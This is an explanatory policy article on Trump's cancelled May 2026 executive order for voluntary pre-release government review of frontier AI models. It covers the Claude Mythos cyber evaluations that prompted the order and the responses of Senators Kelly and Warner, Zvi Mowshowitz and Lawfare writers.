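# Reactions to Trump's cancellation of the May 2026 AI executive order: Senator Mark Kelly and the commentators

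## The order Trump declined to sign on May 21, 2026

On Thursday, May 21, 2026, US President Donald Trump called off the signing of an executive order on artificial intelligence and cybersecurity about three hours before the ceremony. The order would have set up a voluntary process for federal agencies to examine frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, before their developers released them more widely. Trump told reporters that he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. On June 2, he signed a similar order.

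The text he declined to sign, the May draft, leaked within a day. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reprints it in full, so readers can check the press accounts against the wording. Several of those accounts are wrong on points that matter to the later argument.

### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. Congress does not vote on it, and agencies can carry it out only with the legal powers and money Congress has already given them. The closing section of the May draft makes the order subject to both existing law and available appropriations. Under the same section, the order creates no new right that a person or company could enforce against the government in court, so a developer worried about the secrecy of its model could not have sued based on the order alone.

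A president can also revoke an earlier order by signing a new one. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump rescinded the AI order that Joe Biden had signed in 2023. Under Biden's order, developers were supposed to test their models for safety and tell the government about any that might have military uses, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

### Mythos and the case for looking first

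The May draft grew out of the government's response to one model. On April 7, 2026, the San Francisco company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that, because of the model's skill at hacking, it did not plan to make it generally available. Almost all software contains flaws, and a few of them let an outsider crash a machine, steal data or take control. Finding such flaws and writing the code to exploit them used to take expertise that few people have. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in a few weeks Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that it found nearly all of them without human steering. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. In Linux, which runs most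 of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. This program, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders repair their systems before attackers had equally strong tools. The May draft includes a similar idea in its provisions on "trusted partners".

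Boak and O'Brien (2026) reported in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* that some people in the industry suspected this warning was a marketing ploy. But David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI and crypto "czar" until March and who often criticizes Anthropic, said on his podcast that it was "more on the real side".

Independent tests support him, within limits. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Before April 2025, no model could complete any of them. The institute also ran a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, doing so in 3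 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target. Mythos also failed a second simulation, built around industrial equipment. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that by mid-May a newer version had finished the second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and the first in 6 of 10.

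Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, predicted in April that other companies would have systems like Mythos within months, and that Chinese models with similar abilities, free for anyone to download, would follow a year to a year and a half after that. By the time of the cancellation, OpenAI had GPT-5.5, which Kahn (2026) describes in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* as almost as capable as Mythos.

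Within days of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about the model, according to Binkley and O'Brien's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026). On April 17 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went to the White House for talks that both sides described in friendly terms, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026), though in February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. He did so because the company wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use them in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. The White House still opposed Anthropic's proposal in late April to widen access to Mythos to about 120 companies, according to a Wall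 Street Journal report cited in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026).

The government already had a body that tested models before release, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced the new name and a "pro-innovation" mission. CAISI tests models under agreements with their developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 5, 2026) announced Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI as new partners and reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of models still unreleased. Developers often provide versions with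 safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what a model can do when it does not refuse.

It was less clear whether CAISI could handle a model like Mythos. Kahn points out that its experts do not necessarily have access to classified information or the command of advanced hacking methods found elsewhere in government. The new agreements partly address this by allowing testing in classified settings and letting evaluators from other agencies take part. Still, according to a Washington Post account that Kahn cites, the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies argued heatedly over who should be in charge. In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* (2026), a former federal official said that earlier government testing had involved "a lot of hand holding" from the companies, which explained what they expected a model to do, but that agencies now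 felt ready to test models themselves.

### What the May draft contained

The draft, titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security," has five sections. The first, on policy, states that the United States leads in AI because it refuses to stifle innovation with heavy regulation, but that advanced models also raise new national security questions.

Section 2 is the longest and deals almost entirely with the government's own defenses. Most of its deadlines fall 30 days after signing.

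- The Committee on National Security Systems and the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) would give priority to defending national security and military networks.
- The Secretary of Homeland Security, through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would issue binding directives for civilian federal networks. CISA would also help states, localities and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to obtain defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate.
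- The Treasury would form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure, who would take part voluntarily.
- The White House budget office would look for existing grant money to support the development of AI that detects software flaws.
- The government's personnel office would have 60 days to expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists.

If dozens of organizations use powerful models to scan the same widely used software, they will duplicate one another's work and overwhelm its maintainers with reports, some of them false alarms. To prevent this, the clearinghouse would divide up the scanning, confirm which flaws are real, decide which to repair first and coordinate the distribution of patches. Gold and Holmes, in *White House postpones executive order on AI*, describe its task as fixing vulnerabilities in unreleased AI models, but the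 draft refers to software in general. Several observers were puzzled that the Treasury would lead the clearinghouse, because CISA and NIST usually do such work. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, suggest that the choice may reflect Bessent's large part in the response to Mythos.

Section 3 drew most of the attention. It would have given the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to build a process for reviewing models before release. The NSA is an intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks.

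The agencies would first have developed a classified test of how well AI models can carry out or assist hacking, and set a threshold on it. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, would have determined which models were above the threshold and therefore counted as "covered frontier models". Only hacking ability mattered, so a model with alarming knowledge of biology but mediocre hacking skills would have fallen outside the definition. The draft does not mention CAISI, and it lists the director of NIST only among the officials whom the three lead agencies would have consulted in setting up the process.

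A developer with a new model could then ask the government whether it met the definition. If it did, the developer could give federal agencies access to it "for a period of up to 90 days", under rules protecting the developer's secrets and intellectual property. The developer and the government would together choose which trusted partners received the model next, so that operators of critical infrastructure could strengthen their systems early.

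Many reports got the 90 days wrong. The day before the planned signing, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described access "at least 90 days before public release". In the draft, 90 days is a maximum, and the period ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which would normally happen before public release. A developer could therefore have offered the government a week and stayed within the terms. The draft also set no length for the partner stage, so a full 90 days with the agencies followed by some months with partners would have kept a model from the public for much longer than 90 days. Some companies had asked for a government window of about 14 days, according to Gold and Holmes.

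Participation was voluntary throughout. Section 3 describes what developers "would be able to" do and sets no penalty for a company that stays out. The draft also gave the agencies no power to delay or stop the release of a model that worried them. Mitchell (2026) had reported in *SCOOP* on May 20 that the order would put off deciding what to do if the vetting found a model dangerous, and the leaked text confirms her report.

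The section closes with a clause, 3(c), against reading it as a licensing regime, in which developers need government permission to release a model. Under the clause, nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The clause was already in the May draft, although some websites present it as a concession that the White House added to the June order. Frazier and Rozenshtein quoted it from the leak on May 26, a week before the June signing. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a Washington lobbying firm's comparison of the two texts, finds only two notable differences, a window of 30 days instead of 90 and a formal role for the Secretary of Commerce. Clause 3(c) could not bind Congress or a later president, who could revoke the whole order.

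Section 4 directed the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It relied on existing criminal statutes and created no new offense.

### From the first reports to the cancellation

The public first heard of a possible order on May 4, when the New York Times reported that the White House was discussing a working group of technology executives and officials to design some form of oversight. Officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the week before. One option was a formal government review of new models. Some officials wanted the government to have first access to models but no power to block their release. In response to the story, a White House official said only that talk of potential orders was "speculation", according to Reuters' *White House considers government reviews for AI models, NYT reports* (2026).

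The belief that Trump turned down a mandatory review probably dates from that week. AFP's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026) described the plan in the Times story as "requiring" government oversight. On May 6 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, went further, saying that future models that might create vulnerabilities should reach the public only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as reported in Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market, so the comparison implied a license. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, posted a reply of sorts the same day, saying that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". According to the Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive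 Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026), her post was a sign that an FDA-style approval regime was unlikely.

Over two weeks, the administration moved away from a required review, and Tech Policy Press' *Trump abandons FDA for AI proposal* describes how the draft was rewritten to forbid mandatory licensing. Trump did not reject compulsory testing when he declined to sign the order on May 21, because it had already been dropped from the text.

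Officials from several agencies spent weeks negotiating the wording, and the White House put off the signing more than once. Companies began to receive details on the night of Tuesday, May 19, according to *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* (Wendler, Nickel and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported the voluntary process. On Wednesday the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to an Oval Office ceremony the following afternoon. Some company executives were already on planes when the White House called off the event on Thursday.

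Binkley and O'Brien's Associated Press report of the cancellation is time-stamped 2:15 p.m. on May 21. A few pages date the cancellation to May 22 instead. PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026), for instance, gives the planned date of the ceremony as "Thursday, May 22, 2026", but May 22 was a Friday. The mistake is easy to make because Politico published the leaked draft that day.

Trump told reporters in the Oval Office that day that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order, but he did not name them. His main concern was competition. He said the United States was leading China and "everybody", and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026), which has the fullest version of his remarks, also quotes him crediting AI with "tremendous numbers of jobs" and saying the order "could have been a blocker".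 He may have been objecting to the 90-day window, the only part of the draft with an obvious bearing on how fast companies could release models, but his remarks do not confirm this. Trump said he had "postponed" the signing, and he set no new date.

Some of Nextgov's anonymous sources offered a more mundane explanation, that several chief executives could not attend. Other reports pointed to Trump's phone calls. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* named three men who had spoken with him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning: Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Musk's xAI and Zuckerberg's Meta both develop advanced AI models. Sacks was no longer czar, though some coverage still gave him the title. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that he had left the post in late March, at the end of the 130 days that the law allows a special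 government employee, and had become co-chair of the president's advisory council on science and technology. Zuckerberg sits on the same council. Musk and Meta both say that the conversations took place only after Trump had made up his mind.

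## Senator Mark Kelly's criticism and his AI for America plan

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona saw the reported phone calls as the central issue. Kelly is a Democrat, a former Navy officer and space shuttle pilot, and a possible candidate for president in 2028. On May 22, the day after the cancellation, he published a piece about it on the newsletter site Substack. *READ: Kelly Posts Piece on Trump Folding to Big Tech on AI*, his press release from the same day, contains the main passages and opens with his claim that America cannot lead in AI if its policy depends on "whichever billionaire gets the President on the phone last".

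### A modest order, dropped under pressure

Kelly begins by describing the order, relying on press reports, and avoids the common mistake of calling its review compulsory. He slightly overstates the order's scope by writing of "risks and vulnerabilities" in general, when the May draft covered only hacking.

Kelly thinks the order did not go "nearly far enough" for a technology that is changing so rapidly. He writes that it should "bother everyone" that even this "modest step" was apparently too much once a few powerful technology executives pushed back. If executives can stop a voluntary review, they can presumably stop anything stronger, including whatever Kelly would prefer.

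That argument depends on the executives having stopped the order, and Kelly becomes more certain that they did as he goes on. He writes "apparently" when he first mentions the pushback, but by the end he states without qualification that when "powerful billionaires got him on the phone, he backed down". Musk and Meta dispute that sequence of events, and on May 22 only a small circle of people could have known which account was right.

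Kelly ends the piece by drawing on his careers in the Navy and at NASA, which taught him that people in charge of high-stakes technology cannot "just hope everything works out". They have to test, plan, ask hard questions and build safeguards, and he insists that none of this is "anti-innovation". He is responding to Trump, who said he didn't sign the order because he feared losing the lead over China. Kelly also wants American companies to lead the world, but he thinks they will only if they deploy AI safely. He accuses Trump of putting short-term company profits first.

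The comparison with spaceflight supports a stronger measure than the one Trump dropped. NASA could keep a shuttle on the launch pad if a test went badly, whereas the May draft gave agencies no power to hold back a model. But the comparison does little to answer Trump's worry about speed, because the shuttle had no Chinese competitor that could get ahead during a month's delay. Kelly doesn't estimate how long a review would delay American developers, so he and Trump are simply asserting opposite things about how testing would affect the race with China.

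### The AI Horizon Fund

Senator Mark Kelly had published his own plan, *AI for America*, eight months before the cancellation. It is a roadmap of about 20 pages, not a bill, and he describes its contents as "only the start of the conversation". He presented it on September 17, 2025, at a conference in Washington, where he argued that the country needed "the right framework in place to lead the world in AI", according to Axios' *Mark Kelly: "We will fall behind" without AI framework* (2025).

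Kelly says that many people have written AI roadmaps but few explain who will pay for them. He proposes the AI Horizon Fund, a federal trust fund that the largest AI companies would pay into. Its spending would be mandatory, meaning that a standing law would provide the money without a yearly vote in Congress.

Kelly lists three possible sources of revenue without choosing among them:

- charges for large-scale use of public resources such as power, water and land
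- a share of the profits from digital advertising tools that use AI
- a share of "AI-based revenue windfalls"

Kelly also suggests using money from outdated federal programs to start the fund. The roadmap doesn't give tax rates, thresholds for which companies would pay, or an estimate of the total. Educators, workers, unions, experts and industry would advise on the spending. Kelly wants the fund's governance "insulated from short-term political or business pressures", so the worry behind his May piece was already there in 2025.

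When the roadmap came out, the news outlet Puck pointed out that Kelly hoped to tap the "enormous profits" of AI companies, but few large technology companies other than chipmakers like Nvidia were making a profit from AI. A tax on AI profits would have raised little in 2025. Charges for electricity or water would have raised money from unprofitable companies too, but would have added to their losses. Senator Mark Kelly's *In the News*, his office's collection of press coverage, includes the Puck passage and Axios' judgment that there was "no clear path" to enacting the proposals soon.

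### Workers and energy

The largest share of the roadmap concerns jobs. Citing the McKinsey Global Institute, Kelly writes that there could be 12 million job transitions by 2030, as demand for labor grows in some fields and shrinks in others. The fund would pay for union apprenticeships, community college courses and training partnerships with employers. He wants the federal network of job centers to teach people how to use AI, and he wants credentials that employers recognize across state lines.

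Kelly proposes an "AI economic adjustment program" with more generous unemployment insurance for people who lose their jobs. He cites Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal program for workers displaced by foreign trade, as a cautionary example, saying it was underfunded and too often failed the people it was meant to help. He wants workers to get more warning of layoffs this time. He also asks for limits on intrusive surveillance and "abusive automated management" at work, and wants unions to help decide how employers use AI. Under the plan, the Bureau of Labor Statistics would collect more data on retraining, skills and job losses, some of it in real time.

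Kelly's energy proposals respond to the growth of data centers, which used about 4% of the nation's electricity when he wrote, up from less than 2% in 2018. Some forecasts he cites put the share as high as 12% by 2030. He calculates that this would take more than 50 gigawatts of new generation within five years, or ten times the average consumption of New York City. Utilities traditionally pay for new plants and power lines by raising rates for all their customers, so a new data center can raise a family's electric bill. Kelly wants the companies that need the new equipment to pay for it, even if the expected demand never arrives and the equipment sits idle.

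Kelly also wants data centers to support the grid with batteries and backup generators when demand is high, and he wants public reporting of their energy and water use. He thinks solar power and batteries alone cannot reliably supply the industry, so he calls for geothermal and nuclear power as well. Most of these principles and recommendations would need further decisions by Congress, the states or utility regulators before anyone could apply them.

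### What the roadmap offers on testing

The two pages on safety near the end contain the passage closest to the canceled order. Kelly writes that developers must rigorously test new models for potential misuse before releasing them, and that "one approach" is to require red-teaming by trusted entities, including government agencies that the fund would support. Red-teaming means having people attack a system or try to misuse it to find its weaknesses before others do. He suggests that the national laboratories and public safety agencies could do this work.

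Such a requirement would go further than the May draft, which was voluntary. It would also cover more, since Kelly writes about misuse in general, not only hacking. The agencies would also have a source of money for the testing.

But the May draft set out a procedure with deadlines, a threshold, named agencies and rules for protecting trade secrets, while Kelly's version is one suggestion in a short passage. He does not specify which models the requirement would cover, how long the testers would have, or what would happen if a model did badly. The May draft also left open what would follow a poor result, but this matters more in a compulsory scheme, where a developer would need to know whether to expect a delay, required changes to the model or a ban.

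Kelly then asks how armed forces should use AI on the battlefield, who should be accountable when it causes harm, and how governments should respond to serious incidents, and he invites experts, industry and the public to help find answers. The Reason Foundation's *Democrats pivot on AI* pointed out how little of his AI for America plan dealt with models themselves. The foundation, a libertarian think tank, contrasted the plan, whose main idea was to tax AI companies, with earlier Democratic proposals that emphasized strong regulation of how companies develop and deploy models. A reader who knew only Kelly's May piece, with its call to test and build safeguards, would probably expect the plan to focus more on regulating models than on taxing companies.

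### From roadmap to bills

In January 2026, Kelly told Axios that he hoped the roadmap would become a series of bills that year (*Sen. Mark Kelly: Americans worried about affordability, not AI race*). He emphasized household costs because he did not think most voters cared much about the race with China while they were dealing with rising prices. You can tell people that AI will solve medical problems someday, he said, but parents who cannot afford to let their child play soccer have a more pressing problem. He said data centers were probably the most visible part of AI to voters, but were still not among their top three concerns.

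Axios also asked Kelly about Trump's earlier order against state AI laws. He replied that Trump could work with him on rules to protect people in all 50 states, but would not, "because he is on the side of CEOs and the wealthiest Americans". Kelly had therefore formed his opinion of Trump and the technology executives four months before the canceled signing, and he interpreted the cancellation in line with it, though that does not make his May accusation wrong.

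In a March talk at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, Kelly offered his AI for America roadmap as a possible starting point for Senate work on regulation. "The idea is to make this worker centric," he said, according to MeriTalk. Urbach (2026) reports in *Kelly Outlines His Vision For AI Regulation* that Kelly wanted to keep Congress from repeating its failures on social media.

Kelly has turned several parts of the roadmap into legislation. One of the first bills was the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which he introduced with Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. Kelly's office explained in *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation* that the bill would prepare the National Security Agency to spot and counter attempts to steal or exploit American AI systems. The May draft gave the agency a leading part in testing models, whereas Kelly and Young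 want it to protect AI companies from foreign attackers, and their bill would not have it check whether new models are dangerous.

On June 10, eight days after Trump signed the June order, Kelly introduced the AI DATA Act with Young and Jim Banks, the other Republican senator from Indiana. The bill closely follows the roadmap's recommendation on labor statistics. According to Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly, Banks, Young Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track, Inform AI's Impact*, it would authorize and modernize federal surveys of hiring, layoffs, careers and time use. The Census Bureau would ask businesses about AI every quarter for 10 years, and the Labor and Commerce departments would publish a yearly report on AI and the workforce. The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions the same day, according to wtfvote.us' *A bill to authorize certain labor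 market data collection activities* (2026).

Kelly has also introduced a Senior Chatbot Protection Act, which he discussed at a hearing of the Senate's committee on aging (*At Senate Aging Hearing, Kelly Highlights Legislation He Introduced*). He and Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican congressman from Pennsylvania, urged the administration to write labor unions' AI principles into federal policy and purchasing. In their letter, summarized in *Kelly, Fitzpatrick Lead Bipartisan Letter Backing AFL-CIO AI Principles to Protect Workers*, they asked that workers have some recourse when an automated system affects their jobs.

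### The September 2026 bill

The proposal for the fund reached the Senate on September 24, 2026, as the Make AI Work for Americans Act. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) describes the mechanisms that the roadmap lacked. The largest technology companies would pay new taxes on digital advertising revenue, on AI usage (measured by the data that models generate) and on the "excess profits" of AI firms. Congress would start the fund with $30 billion, which the fund would repay to the Treasury over time. A council of AI experts, including people from labor, higher education and workforce development, would oversee the fund.

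The three taxes include some form of the advertising and windfall ideas from 2025, but no charge for power, water and land. The first two taxes fall on revenue and usage, so they could raise money even from a company whose AI business loses money, which partly answers Puck's objection. It is unknown how much they would raise. Roll Call asked Kelly's office for an annual estimate but did not get an immediate reply.

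The bill's clearest promise is to provide unemployment benefits that would replace at least 75% of lost wages for 26 weeks. A worker who had earned $1,000 a week would receive at least $750 a week, or $19,500 over the full period. The bill would also support small businesses and fund paid service programs that lead to jobs requiring human judgment, trust or physical presence. *Mark Kelly announces plan for AI regulation* (O'Sullivan, 2026) also lists power and water infrastructure among the fund's uses, but Roll Call places the energy recommendations in Kelly's broader plan.

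Kelly's tone toward the companies has hardened since he launched the roadmap. At the launch, he called the fund a "partnership" between the public and the companies that build AI or profit from it, according to *ICYMI: Kelly Discusses his New AI for America Roadmap*. When he announced the bill in a Senate speech on September 22, 2026, he said "we can't expect corporations to help us out of the goodness of their hearts".

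Blog for Arizona's *In a Senate Floor Speech* (2026) quotes mainly warnings of danger from the opening of Kelly's speech. Kelly described sitting in the shuttle on top of four and a half million pounds of fuel, where a catastrophic failure was always close and the crew had to listen to the alarms. "Nobody is steering the ship," he said of AI. He said people inside the industry were discussing the chance that AI "will kill us all by the end of the decade", while Trump called Americans' fears a hoax and the White House lobbied against regulation. He criticized House Speaker Mike Johnson for saying that Congress was not qualified to write guardrails, and for leaving on a seven-week recess while "the master alarm is flashing".

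Kelly's bill would tax companies and help workers. As Roll Call describes it, the bill would not require anyone to test a model. Supporters quoted in Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) likewise praise its training, benefits and taxes. Even Mieke Eoyang, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, writes there about job displacement and costs and does not mention hacking. The bill does list "mitigating harms associated with increased adoption of artificial intelligence" among the fund's purposes. A later council might read that broadly enough to pay for safety research, but this would not give the government access to a model before its release.

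None of these bills would replace the canceled review. The only part of Kelly's plan that would is the roadmap's suggestion of required red-teaming, which he has not turned into legislation. The September bill had no co-sponsors when he introduced it. His criticism of Trump can still be right, since a senator can object to how a president makes decisions without offering a rival bill. But "nearly far enough" implies that Kelly has a stronger measure in mind, and his bills do not contain one.

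### Mark Warner's response to the June order

Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had worked on pre-release testing for longer than Kelly. His *Warner Statement on Trump's AI Executive Order* (2026) came out on June 2, when Trump signed the revised order, whereas Kelly had been responding to an order that Trump had just dropped. In it, Warner salutes the proposal for testing "on a collaborative basis" and strongly supports giving the National Security Agency the lead. Unlike Kelly, he does not complain that a voluntary scheme is too weak.

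Warner argues that a new order could not make up for the years already lost. He calls it "a rehash" of Biden's 2023 order, bipartisan bills and his own committee's work. The committee had put a provision directing the NSA to evaluate frontier models into each of its last three annual intelligence bills, and he says Trump's allies rebuffed it in 2024 and 2025. Meanwhile, he says, the administration dismantled information-sharing programs and the agency that protects critical infrastructure.

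Warner also warns that the administration might use the testing partnerships to press companies into changing their products or terms of service for "partisan or legally questionable objectives", a danger Kelly's published passages don't mention. The background notes to Warner's statement mention that the administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after their dispute over military use. Kelly has the opposite fear, that technology executives have too much influence over the president. Warner's concern would carry more weight if testing were required, as in Kelly's roadmap, because a company could not escape the pressure by declining to take part.

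On July 21, Senator Mark Warner presented his own legislative agenda, the "Framework for America's AI Future". It has four priorities: building AI infrastructure responsibly, promoting competition and safety, preparing workers for disruption, and strengthening the country's national security advantage (Warner, 2026).

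## Zvi Mowshowitz and Lawfare: the cost of having no settled process

Kelly objected to the people who influenced the president and to how little the order would have done. Zvi Mowshowitz, an independent writer, and two legal scholars at Lawfare, an online publication on national security law, were more troubled that a few phone calls could settle the question. They argued that the government had no dependable way to decide what to do about powerful models.

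Mowshowitz is a former trader and professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering. He writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a newsletter with a very long weekly roundup of AI news. He thinks that AI smarter than people could kill everyone, and he favors some regulation of the most capable models, though he is not generally sympathetic to regulators. His *AI #173* (2026) contains the slogan "FDA Delenda Est", Latin for "the FDA must be destroyed". Kevin Hassett had cited the FDA as a model for reviewing AI.

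### What Mowshowitz wrote in May

Mowshowitz was complaining about improvised policy before the cancellation. In early May, his *The AI Ad Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* (2026) responded to the first reports of an order and to the White House's refusal to let Anthropic widen access to Mythos. "Prior restraint" is a legal term for government action that stops a publication in advance, and he applies it to the release of AI models. He doubted that the White House had any legal authority over who used Mythos, but he thought Anthropic was wise not to test this by widening access anyway.

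According to Mowshowitz, the European Union was pressing Anthropic to give key European firms access, and the company wanted to agree, but the White House refused. He could not tell whether officials wanted to protect American security, punish the Europeans or hack them. With a written standard, people could at least have checked the decision against it. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, had warned that informal decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favor companies with connections. Mowshowitz agreed, adding that such decisions invite corruption and that companies cannot plan around them.

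Mowshowitz thought government review of model releases would be good if it covered only the leading labs' biggest models and followed formal procedures that were hard to abuse. He also thought such a review would eventually be necessary, but he expected something worse, because governments that fail to prepare "end up doing ad-hoc things in the heat of the moment". Even if the plan reported that week came to nothing, he thought a similar one was "mostly a matter of time".

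On May 21, hours before the cancellation, Mowshowitz's *AI 169 New Knowledge* predicted an order without formal enforcement. Testing would be "voluntary", he wrote, "but the air quotes apply", meaning that companies would have little real choice.

Mowshowitz first responded to the cancellation a week later, in *AI #170* on May 28. He wrote that Trump had postponed the order indefinitely and had probably killed everything in it except the work on securing critical infrastructure. He added that American AI policy would "continue to be maximally ad hoc". He titled the section on the cancellation "Our Offer Is Nothing", his summary of the position of David Sacks and others who wanted no government review.

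Mowshowitz quotes Politico reporters who described three camps in the White House. Sacks wanted little or no regulation. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Emil Michael, another Pentagon official, wanted more barriers for models like Mythos. Susie Wiles and Scott Bessent, in the middle, wanted developers to give the government a voluntary first look. Mowshowitz found it absurd to call this a middle position, because a voluntary look was "the absolute least you could do" and, by Sacks' own account, the labs were already offering one.

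Mowshowitz took one of Sacks' objections seriously. Sacks had reportedly warned that the order could delay incremental updates, and the officials who drafted it replied that minor updates would not have to wait. Mowshowitz still thought a maximum wait of 90 days was long, even for a major release, because 90 days had become "an entire product cycle". Outside testers, including CAISI and its British counterpart, often had only a few days with an early version of a model, which he considered too short.

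Mowshowitz treats the order as close to nothing, which is hard to reconcile with his reading of clause 3(c), the disclaimer about licensing, as a confession. He thinks you write such a sentence only "when you are definitely doing the thing" it denies. If the order was a disguised license, Sacks had reason to worry. The disclaimer is also weak evidence of bad faith, since lawyers often add such clauses just to settle doubts.

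He was also wrong to think, on May 28, that the language on testing models before release was unlikely to return. Trump signed it five days later.

### Why he preferred the June order to nothing

Mowshowitz set out his fuller argument on June 3, after the episode had ended. He wrote that the faction offering nothing had seemed for several days to have won, but that doing nothing was never going to be enough because calls for regulation were growing. As an example, he quoted Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, who wanted the largest developers to submit to outside audits. He was writing with hindsight, but he had made much the same prediction in early May. His May 28 post also reported that the governor of Illinois intended to sign a law requiring audits of frontier developers, so the push for regulation was continuing at the state level while the federal order looked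 dead.

Mowshowitz described the review in the June order as compulsory in practice. A lab could decline, but a president has many ways to hurt a company that refuses him, most obviously by withdrawing federal contracts. He therefore expected every lab with a sufficiently capable model to participate. Officials could then drag out the process beyond 30 days, ask for unrelated concessions, or favor some companies when they helped choose the trusted partners.

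He also wanted CAISI to run the tests, because he expected a spy agency to put its own needs first. He accepted that the test questions had to stay secret but wanted the results made public. He asked what the next president, who takes office in 2029, might do with the powers Trump was assembling.

Mowshowitz granted that the arrangement might be worse than having none, as Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had both argued while the order seemed dead. He still supported it. He thought it added little to the danger of abuse, since a president who wants to interfere with AI companies can always sign another order, and he did not expect the lack of an arrangement to last long.

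Mowshowitz also thought the chance for a better design had passed. He cited the frontier-model provisions of Biden's 2023 order and SB 1047, a California bill, vetoed by Governor Gavin Newsom in 2024, that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. People had argued over those texts clause by clause, partly to guard against abuse by a future government. Now policy had to come from the Trump White House, so Mowshowitz wanted to accept the June order and see it made law as soon as possible.

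A president could not rewrite a law with a signature. But a law copied from the order would also fix in place the secrecy and the NSA's leading role, both of which he disliked. His plan depends on Congress improving the text before adopting it. He was not very hopeful about that, and he saw a substantial chance that he would regret supporting the order.

### Lawfare's warning about panicked regulation

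Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, and Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, published their Lawfare article on May 26, when the order still looked dead. They reason that if Trump could not accept even the order's optional review, the opponents' real objection was to "the government having any settled role at all". They write that voluntary cooperation, which might seem like the least an administration would accept, is "the ceiling" under this one.

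They expected the government to keep getting access to models anyway, through back channels and on terms set case by case. They described this alternative in Ball's words, as "opaque and essentially lawless". Ball also opposed the order, so he was not defending the order with this phrase.

Ball and Frazier's *Kicking the Tires* (2026), an article written three weeks earlier, helps explain the word "lawless". They looked for a statute that would let a president force labs to submit models for testing and did not find a convincing one. The most likely candidate was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets presidents direct private companies to put defense contracts first. Biden had used it to require model testing, but they concluded that compelled disclosure of a model "does not fit neatly" into any of its powers. If they are right, no law sets the terms when a lab hands over a model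 under pressure.

Ball and Frazier proposed that labs voluntarily give CAISI two or three weeks with a new model. If CAISI found a serious danger, CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, could draw on an existing emergency fund to help hospitals, local governments and others prepare. They argued that labs would agree to avoid releasing a model shortly before an election and then facing claims that hackers had used it to tamper with the results. Frazier and Rozenshtein describe the May draft as similar, though it allowed a much longer window and put the NSA in charge of the benchmark.

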